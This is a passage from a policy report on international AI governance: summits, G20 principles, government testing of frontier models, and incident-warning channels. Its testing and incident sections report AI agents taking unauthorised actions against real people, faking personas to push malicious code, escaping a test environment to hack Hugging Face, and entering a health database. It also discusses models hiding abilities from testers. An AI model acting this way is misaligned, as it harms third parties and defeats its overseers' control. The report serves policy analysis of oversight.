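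The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, tests models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the answers and notice when a company changes them, which is harder with pledges scattered across company websites. But the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and companies don't have to answer.

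G7 members updated the framework in May 2026, alongside a meeting of digital ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on additional sources of data, and the G7 is encouraging companies to adopt the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. If companies describe incidents in the same terms, governments can compare them across countries. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* reports that the ministers focused mainly on protecting children online, but also stressed the need to stay ahead of cyber attacks and of chemical and biological threats.

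A month later in Évian, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations and did not mention the Hiroshima Process in any of their texts. American reluctance is a plausible reason, since the Trump administration had already complained about G7 codes of conduct and any member can block a G7 text, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the United States had not stopped the update in May. France also had its own priorities as host, and the Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency, had no obvious champion. Child safety was easy to agree on, and the leaders spent the rest of their AI discussions on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

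The OECD can keep collecting reports without a mention from the leaders, but the omission reduces the pressure on companies to take part. That pressure is unlikely to grow soon, because the United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, according to the G7 Research Group (2025).

### The Carolina Principles

One clear advantage of the G20 over the G7 is that it includes China, so its agreements can cover nearly all frontier developers. In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. That is encouraging, though diplomats who need consensus would tend to remove such language whatever their governments thought.

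The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and used it to discourage regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that, before innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said the US would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 2 September the ministers adopted the non-binding *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules, to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot handle, and to consider what societies lose when they adopt a technology late. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles in December 2026 at Trump's golf club near Miami.

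Press reports made the principles sound stronger than they are. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), for instance, describes them as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the adopted text contains no such call and does not mention AI by name. Under that text, members should preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

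Domino Theory reports that China and the United States both signed, and it saw some common ground in this. Both could sign because the principles hardly constrain either country. China already requires companies to submit generative AI models to its internet regulator for security tests before releasing them to the public. The United States says it does not require licensing. Ministers agreed to apply the principles flexibly and in line with national circumstances, so both countries can keep their current policies.

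In the wider statement that the G20 (2026) published on the same day, the ministers expressed confidence that competition alongside standards can help make AI models secure and trustworthy, and affirmed that consumers will decide which models suit them best. Consumer choice may work for a chatbot that gives poor answers, since its users can switch, but it does not work for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because that user has no reason to switch and the victims have no choice. The statement does not address biological misuse or loss of control. A companion text, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), is about skills and jobs.

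### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and wants to move the group in nearly the opposite direction. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

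Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, named after the city that will host the summit, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
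- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent checks would do the most to improve on the Seoul commitments, under which companies judge themselves. Burnham told the committee that the experts doing the checks might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If the Compact let developers decide what an expert may publish, governments outside the country concerned would gain little from the checks.

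For now the guardrails are aims that do not specify which models they cover, what counts as an incident or what happens to a developer that refuses an inspection. The AI Security Institute is supposed to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and the guardrails' effect will depend largely on how precise those standards are. Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. The analysis also cites American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions within the British government and a very tight timetable.

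The American position is the largest obstacle. In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", which *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts with Xi's position. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes Burnham's G20 plan as a push for global rules that Trump rejects. The G20 works by consensus, so one member's refusal would keep the Compact out of the leaders' declaration.

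Britain has two ways around this. It could argue that the Compact fits the Carolina Principles, which accept new rules for problems that existing law cannot handle. No existing law for banks, hospitals or aircraft deals with an AI system that improves itself beyond human control. American officials might also find it awkward to oppose independent checks abroad after asking their own companies to hire auditors. Alternatively, Britain could invite willing governments to sign outside the formal G20 process, which would be much easier. Enikos' headline refers to a coalition of the willing, which suggests this approach. But a Compact without the United States would leave out most frontier development, unless the American companies signed for themselves as they did in Seoul.

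Burnham takes Gordon Brown's G20 presidency as a model, according to Enikos. Brown brought governments together in London in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. That summit created the Financial Stability Board, which has a permanent staff and reviews whether members carry out what they agreed. Burnham's four guardrails have no such body to oversee them. Brown was also responding to a crisis that had already cost every member money, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act on a danger that many of them still consider hypothetical.

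Britain could make its request to other governments more convincing by legislating at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. This avoids burdening British companies with rules that their foreign competitors don't face, but it also means Britain is asking other governments for safeguards it has not yet imposed on developers itself.

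### What to use a summit for

Speed is the format's main strength. Britain and South Korea got the Seoul commitments six months after Bletchley, whereas the UN took more than two years to get from the first draft of the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue. Summits can move this quickly because the companies are few enough for a host to telephone them all. They are well suited to measures that about a dozen developers could adopt immediately, such as a common format for test results.

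Summits give governments useful access to companies, but they are no longer the only forums that do. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union launched a commission of about 44 members that brings heads of state together with executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to Tanner and colleagues, its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Summits still come closer to a negotiation between governments and developers. The Évian meeting was only the second G7 summit in 52 years with a formal session for company leaders, as Kirton (2026) notes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*.

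Executives who attend a summit will also argue for their own interests. At Chapel Hill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told ministers to regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. His advice suits a company that sells AI chips, but it would rule out most measures against catastrophic risk, which aim to prevent harm that has not happened yet. A host who wants such measures should therefore invite independent scientists and safety institutes to the same session to respond.

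Leaving countries out matters less for company pledges than for government texts. Bangladesh's signature would not strengthen OpenAI's promise. But if governments later want every country to write OpenAI's thresholds into law, countries that had no part in choosing them will have good reason to object.

Hosts could improve follow-through on pledges without founding a new organisation. They could add to each pledge a date, a test of whether the company has kept it, and the name of an outside body that will publish the results. The OECD already collects companies' answers under the Hiroshima Process and could add a question about the capability at which each company would halt development. Switzerland could then open the Geneva summit with a list showing which of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework, which have named a point at which they would stop, and which have since weakened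 their promise.

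## Testing models: technical skill, access and confidential information

Under the Seoul commitments, AI companies test their own models and judge the results. A government that wants to check those results needs specialists who can draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, computers to run the tests, and either the developer's permission or a law that gives it access without permission. It must also keep much of what it learns secret. A few governments can do at least part of this, but UN agencies can't, and the need for secrecy would make it hard for them to start.

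### Staff, computing power and time

Testers look for dangerous abilities in several ways. They ask the model questions that require expertise, such as why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and compare its answers with those of specialists. They give novices the same task with and without the model to see how much it helps. To test hacking ability, they use a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into to reach a protected file. This work requires biologists and hackers as well as AI engineers, and AI companies usually pay them more than governments do.

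Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

The computers matter because a model tested with too little computing power looks safer than it is, and a ministry could then falsely reassure its government. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, researchers gave models different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could usually finish cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could usually finish tasks of about 14 hours. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert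 roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so last year's budget may understate what this year's models can do.

Testers also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With several weeks, evaluators can design tests for a particular model and rerun those that failed for technical reasons. But longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so companies have a reason to keep them short.

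### What each level of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model:

| Access | What testers can do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product as a customer would | Abilities that the product's filters hide, and any danger before it reaches the public |
| Black-box: questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Find dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards before release | Abilities that the model conceals or the testers fail to draw out |
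| Grey-box: a partial view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measure abilities more precisely | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| White-box: full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model | Search for hidden abilities by retraining the model and studying its internal activity | How the company uses the model, unless it also shares records and logs |

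With black-box access, testers can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the model writes working attack code, that output is enough to prove the ability, even without access to the weights. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have detected the test and withheld the code. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by supplying a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Without that version, the testers may only be measuring how well the safeguards work.

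White-box access reduces the uncertainty further. A little retraining can bring out an ability that the model would not otherwise show, and its internal activity may suggest that it is concealing something. Testers don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights, because the developer can keep the model on its own computers and give them access through a controlled interface. However, some of the tools for doing this privately are still too slow for very large models.

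Even testers who have a model's weights need logs of internal use and interviews with staff to find out whether AI is speeding up a company's own research, or whether an agent has evaded its controls inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and its safety decisions as well as its models.

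The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the jump is very large or the release depends on the result. This is sensible but slightly circular, since the size of the jump is uncertain until the model has been tested. It would be safer to start with grey-box access for every new frontier model and reduce it only after the early results.

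### A test that reached real people

Secure handling used to mean mainly that testers should not leak a developer's secrets, but since July 2026 it has also meant keeping the model contained. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. Staff had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

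Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's security team stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the runs live.

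The institute now plans live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. It made these mistakes despite being, by Bloomberg's description, the best-funded government AI body in the world. A new testing centre in a country with less experience could easily make worse ones. Any plan to extend testing to many more governments should therefore include the cost of containment. A developer could reasonably insist on containment before handing over a model without its filters.

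### Why test material is dangerous to share

Good test questions about weapons can themselves be hazardous. A question and correct answer about the step where novices usually fail to grow a pathogen are practical advice for a novice. The questions also lose their value if they leak. A developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score well without the underlying skill. A developer could also train the model to refuse those questions and little else.

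Test results are also sensitive because attackers can use them. If a report describes a sequence of prompts that got a model to produce dangerous information, the developer can use it to fix the flaw, but until then anyone else who reads it can use the same prompts. Cyber tests can also reveal unknown flaws in software that hospitals and armies use.

Testing can also expose a developer's secrets. Its model weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and its methods could help a competitor catch up. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies can unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Some of the testers' own knowledge is a state secret. Officials who know how to build a biological weapon, or how their intelligence agency breaks into networks,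 cannot put this into a test that foreigners will read.

Sharing a confidential file becomes riskier as more governments receive it. Suppose each government had a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten governments and about 86% with 193. The real chances are unknown and certainly differ between governments. A UN body also could not easily refuse a file to one member and give it to the rest, and its members include states that other members suspect of running secret weapons programmes.

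Rivals have a further difficulty because the recipient may want to use the information against the sender. If American officials gave China their full cyber tests, they would reveal which attacks they consider most dangerous and perhaps which they can't yet stop. Chinese officials would face the same risk if they shared theirs. Governments in a club of allies often already have cleared staff, agreements on handling classified files and a long record of keeping each other's secrets. A member that leaks also risks losing access to everything else the others share.

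### Who can test a frontier model

The main public bodies differ as much in legal power as in skill:

| Body | Resources | Access to unreleased models | Can it demand access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with major frontier developers | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | A small unit within the federal standards agency | Voluntary agreements with five American developers | No |
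| AI Office, European Union | More than 125 staff for all its work on AI | Limited, as its powers mainly concern models on the European market | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A coalition of Chinese universities and research institutes | No announced agreements with foreign developers | No |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), United Nations | Experts in technical standards, but no frontier testing unit | None | No |

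CAISI began by working with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). It has the widest access to American developers, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the public no right to know what CAISI found.

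The EU has the legal power that Britain and the United States lack. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office also has to write guidance, supervise companies and promote European AI, so only some of its staff can test models. And a company can avoid the law, at least for a while, by keeping a new model out of Europe.

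In China, no single institution has both the technical skill and the authority. Chinese research institutions launched CnAISDA around the Paris summit in February 2025, largely to represent the country in foreign discussions of AI safety. Its members do the technical work. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested Chinese and foreign models for several frontier risks that year and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. The internet regulator has the authority, but its testing standard deals mostly with illegal or politically sensitive content. A foreign government that wanted to compare results on biological weapons might have to talk to both CnAISDA and the regulator.

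The ITU's strength is in standards. It could help countries agree on a common format for reporting tests, including the level of access and the token budget. It would not need to see any dangerous test questions to do this.

Governments can also test some foreign models without asking permission. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so British testers can study these closely. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. Chinese testers cannot examine closed American models in the same way, which gives the United States less reason to offer China an exchange of access. Testing published weights also starts too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

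### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They wanted to compare testing methods so that a result in Tokyo would mean the same as one in London.

Their exercises have shown how difficult that is. For the launch, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. In the next, Singapore-led exercise, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human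 graders. Members then tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. They concentrated on problems in the testing itself and did not try to rank the models.

These exercises were useful, but they provide little evidence about whether the members would trust each other with secrets. The first two used models whose weights were already public, and the agent exercise drew on public benchmarks. None of them required a member to hand over hazardous biological questions or give a foreign institute access to an unreleased model. Britain's closest cooperation of that kind has been with the American government and individual companies, outside the network.

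The members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had dropped "safety" from CAISI's. The new name describes the joint exercises more accurately than the old one. It probably also made staying easier for the Trump administration, which objects to international regulation of AI but supports better measurement.

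China has never been a member of the network. It had no obvious counterpart to the institutes when the network began, and Western governments may not want Chinese officials in a group that could one day handle sensitive results. So far, though, excluding China has protected very little confidential information. The language exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, and Chinese scientists could have taken part without learning anything secret. Inviting China to the next exercise that uses only public models would be an easy way to find out whether the two sides can agree on methods.

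### How the American order of June 2026 affects allies

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days can therefore end well before the public release.

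This gives American testers much more time than outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it makes the work harder to share. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers and does not mention foreign governments. The NSA could still brief its British counterpart, with which it has exchanged intelligence for decades, but briefing Kenya or the EU's AI Office would be much harder. The terms that protect developers may also prevent American officials from passing on what they learn, because the order calls for limits on both use and disclosure.

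The classified process also covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never become a covered model, so allies worried about biological weapons would still depend on CAISI, their own testers or the developer. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing model details together on federal computers could attract attackers, which gives developers another reason to object if the government wants to send copies to ten other governments.

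Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore did not know whether a developer that joined could still share its models with foreign governments, one of the questions Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of a model's pre-release tests for the first time. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, then described a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own review. Asked to explain the policy, an official said "Because they're American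 companies" and added that the aim was to secure American systems first.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first report of the request and the first report of its reversal. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before that.

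There is a case for letting the home government go first. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, fewer people should have it until those flaws are fixed. But Britain uses much of the same software and could help fix it. The episode also showed that the United States can stop Britain's testing body, the most capable one abroad, simply by asking, without passing a law or withdrawing from the network. It could do the same to any UN testing centre that relied on American companies' goodwill.

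Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing information. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to enforcement. It wants CAISI to do the reviews and another agency to impose restrictions, which that agency could do only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. That would make decisions more predictable, but a company's own disclosures could still lead to restrictions.

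### Ways to share less

Governments can share testing methods and keep the results to themselves. Britain already does this with Inspect, free testing software that several other safety institutes also use. Common software means a small institute doesn't have to build everything itself, and it makes results easier to compare. But a country that has the software but no access to a model has nothing new to test, and the best techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities are too risky to publish. Sharing methods therefore works best for the routine parts of testing, such as token budgets, record-keeping and containment.

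A neutral test site could help governments that distrust each other. The developer would bring its model on sealed computers, the testers would bring their secret questions, and both sides would leave with only an agreed score. Switzerland or Singapore might host it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could be an honest broker because it is not an AI superpower, but China would surely remember that Britain shares intelligence with the United States. Moving the weights abroad would also need the home government's permission, and each side would have to make sure the other had not tampered with the computers. Most seriously, the developer could bring a weaker model than the one it uses. The site would suit a single joint test of an agreed model better than routine supervision.

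Governments would not each need to build an institute if they could rely on accredited independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for private auditors, a body that audits the auditors, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify testing firms. Accreditation services in many countries already recognise each other's certificates for ordinary laboratories, so a Brazilian or Indonesian ministry could in principle accept an AI test by a firm that its country's accreditation service had never inspected.

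That could work well between friendly governments. It is less promising between rivals, who need to know that nobody has deceived the auditor. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Private auditors also depend on the companies for access and often for their fees, so a government should ask who pays the auditor before relying on a certificate.

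Tiered disclosure is the most practical remedy for now, since it needs no new site or profession. Testers would give each audience only what it needs:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The dangers tested for, the level of access, the time and token budget, and whether the model crossed the capability threshold |
| All governments | How serious the danger is and what they can do to protect themselves |
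| Safety institutes in the network | Methods, detailed scores and the weaknesses that the developer has repaired |
| The developer and its home government | The questions, working attacks and full logs |

Companies and auditors use a simple version of this when they publish a summary and keep the full report for directors or regulators. But most governments would have to trust the summary, and the few with the full report might leave out findings that embarrass them or their companies. Those few could reduce suspicion by agreeing in advance when to share the details more widely, for example 90 days after the developer has repaired a flaw. They could also let two or three scientists from outside the club read the full report under a secrecy agreement and confirm that the summary is fair. Members of the UN's Scientific Panel would suit this role, since the General Assembly appointed them and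 they do not answer to any government.

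## Warning other governments of AI incidents

Even good testers miss problems, and a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models and data. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the intrusion.

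Hugging Face has users in most countries, and any of them could have downloaded a file that the agents had altered. But no international agreement on AI obliged OpenAI or the US government to warn other governments. The UN's Scientific Panel published its brief on the case on 21 September, about two months later. China had no official AI contact in Washington to ask. Xiao, who works on security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out in early September that the two governments had not held an official AI dialogue since May 2024.

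On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. OpenAI said it happened in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the model had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen records tied to individual patients. The harm seems to have been small, but the public learned of the incident at least twelve weeks later, and other health ministries could have used that time to check their own systems.

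### What a warning system needs

A system for warning other governments has six parts:

1. A definition of an incident. It has to settle, for example, whether an escape during a test counts if nobody gets hurt.
2. A severity trigger. If it is too low, officials will drown in reports and stop reading them. If it is too high, they will hear nothing until the damage is done.
3. A contact point. Someone has to answer at any hour, understand the message and have the authority to act on it.
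4. A time limit. For an agent that is still active this means hours, so the sender must be free to send an incomplete report and correct it later.
5. Protection for what governments share. The sender needs some assurance that the recipient will not use a warning to mount an attack, impose sanctions or embarrass it.
6. An agreed response, such as acknowledging the warning, offering help and holding off on retaliation while both sides establish the facts.

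Warnings matter most between rivals. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. The company's engineers see an intrusion from American computers and may have only hours to judge whether it is an attack. A call from the US government saying that nobody ordered it would help, but a government that had ordered it could make the same call. The warning becomes more believable if it includes something useful or something the United States would rather not share, such as the agent's access credentials or a way to shut it down. Xiao worries about this kind of case, in which a technical failure looks deliberate and triggers retaliation.

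### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the only rivals to have agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent described the proposal as a means of communication, not a treaty, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. The two presidents agreed to the idea within a week.

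The public statements from China and the United States are very short. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. It records a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but replaces AI with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

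Neither text defines an incident, sets a trigger or deadline, or names an office to call. Bessent later spoke of a serious incident involving either government's own models, but a criminal in a third country could also modify an open Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. It is unclear whether China would have to send a warning about such an attack, or whether it would even know.

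Choosing a contact point is hard because so many agencies are involved. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier AI talks. The science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry supported the Chinese side. This time the Treasury is leading the American side, as Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, although the government's model testers work outside it. Wu reported that the two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication, and a warning about an AI agent inside a power grid could plausibly go through either the military channel or the AI dialogue.

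The choice of delegates spoiled the US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts, the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) therefore recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and specialists. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities understand frontier models best while governments manage crises. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis mechanism later.

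### What November added

The channel made little progress in November. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, The Straits Times reported. By 17 November the two governments had not announced a separate date for the promised exchange, and the leaders' meeting may have been meant to be that exchange. The meeting also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan, and it lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

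The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. It does not mention the incident channel or the dialogue. The next day Bessent announced a different result, that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were already using them. That may well be true, but Chinese officials are unlikely to volunteer bad news about a Chinese model if they expect American officials to repeat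 it on television.

The presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Until the two governments fill in the details, the channel is only a promise to talk. It might not have produced a warning about either of the summer's incidents, because in one an American company's agents attacked an American platform, and in the other the victim was Australia.

### Why the two rivals chose a private line

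The United States rejects global governance of AI, so it would not have agreed to a UN channel. But a direct line between two governments creates no organisation and sets no rules for other countries. Existing clubs were also of little use, because the G7 and the network of safety institutes exclude China and the G20 has no permanent staff to answer calls.

Secrecy probably mattered too, although neither government has given it as a reason. Two governments can keep an unrepaired flaw secret more easily than 193 can. China gives up little by accepting a private line, since it can still ask for more at the UN. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, also wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China also gains some status, because Bessent presented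 the channel as a link between the world's first and second AI powers.

Countries outside the September agreement miss its most obvious benefit, a warning when they are in danger. If an American AI agent entered a Kenyan bank's systems, the agreement would not require anyone to warn the Kenyan government. These countries also have no say in which incidents count as serious. American allies may hear of an incident through intelligence channels, but most countries have no such arrangement.

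Private companies can leave the same gap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organisations access so that they could protect themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the scheme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Everyone else's protection depended on how fast software makers repaired the flaws.

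Washington and Beijing could reduce the loss without opening their channel to other countries by agreeing that whichever of them sends a warning also informs any third country where the model has caused harm or is likely to. MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could grow into a wider network of specialists, but they would keep it strictly non-regulatory and separate from WAICO and the G7.

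### The OECD's template and national laws

The OECD has done the most work on definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting template with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The template is useful for comparing incidents afterwards, and a warning system could borrow the OECD's terms. But adopters of the template have to set their own deadlines and choose their own contacts, and the OECD's public monitor only picks up incidents that have already been in the news.

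G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in Évian, and the G7 would be a sensible place to set up a list of emergency contacts. In 1997 the group, which then included Russia, created a network of round-the-clock contacts for computer crime, and more than 80 countries have since joined. A list of AI contacts could spread in the same way, although China might refuse to join one the G7 had started.

A government cannot pass on a warning it never received, and national laws require companies to report incidents to governments, a step that international schemes tend to skip. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the type of harm.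 China's rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines, of one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for other major incidents, but they were not written with escaped AI agents in mind.

These laws are not yet consistent with each other, and their definitions leave gaps. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer counts only in some circumstances, so the Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified. The law allows California to pass reports to federal authorities but does not mention foreign ones. Governments could fix both problems without a treaty by expanding the definition to include escapes that reach outside systems and by permitting their agencies to forward urgent reports abroad.

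### The nuclear convention of 1986

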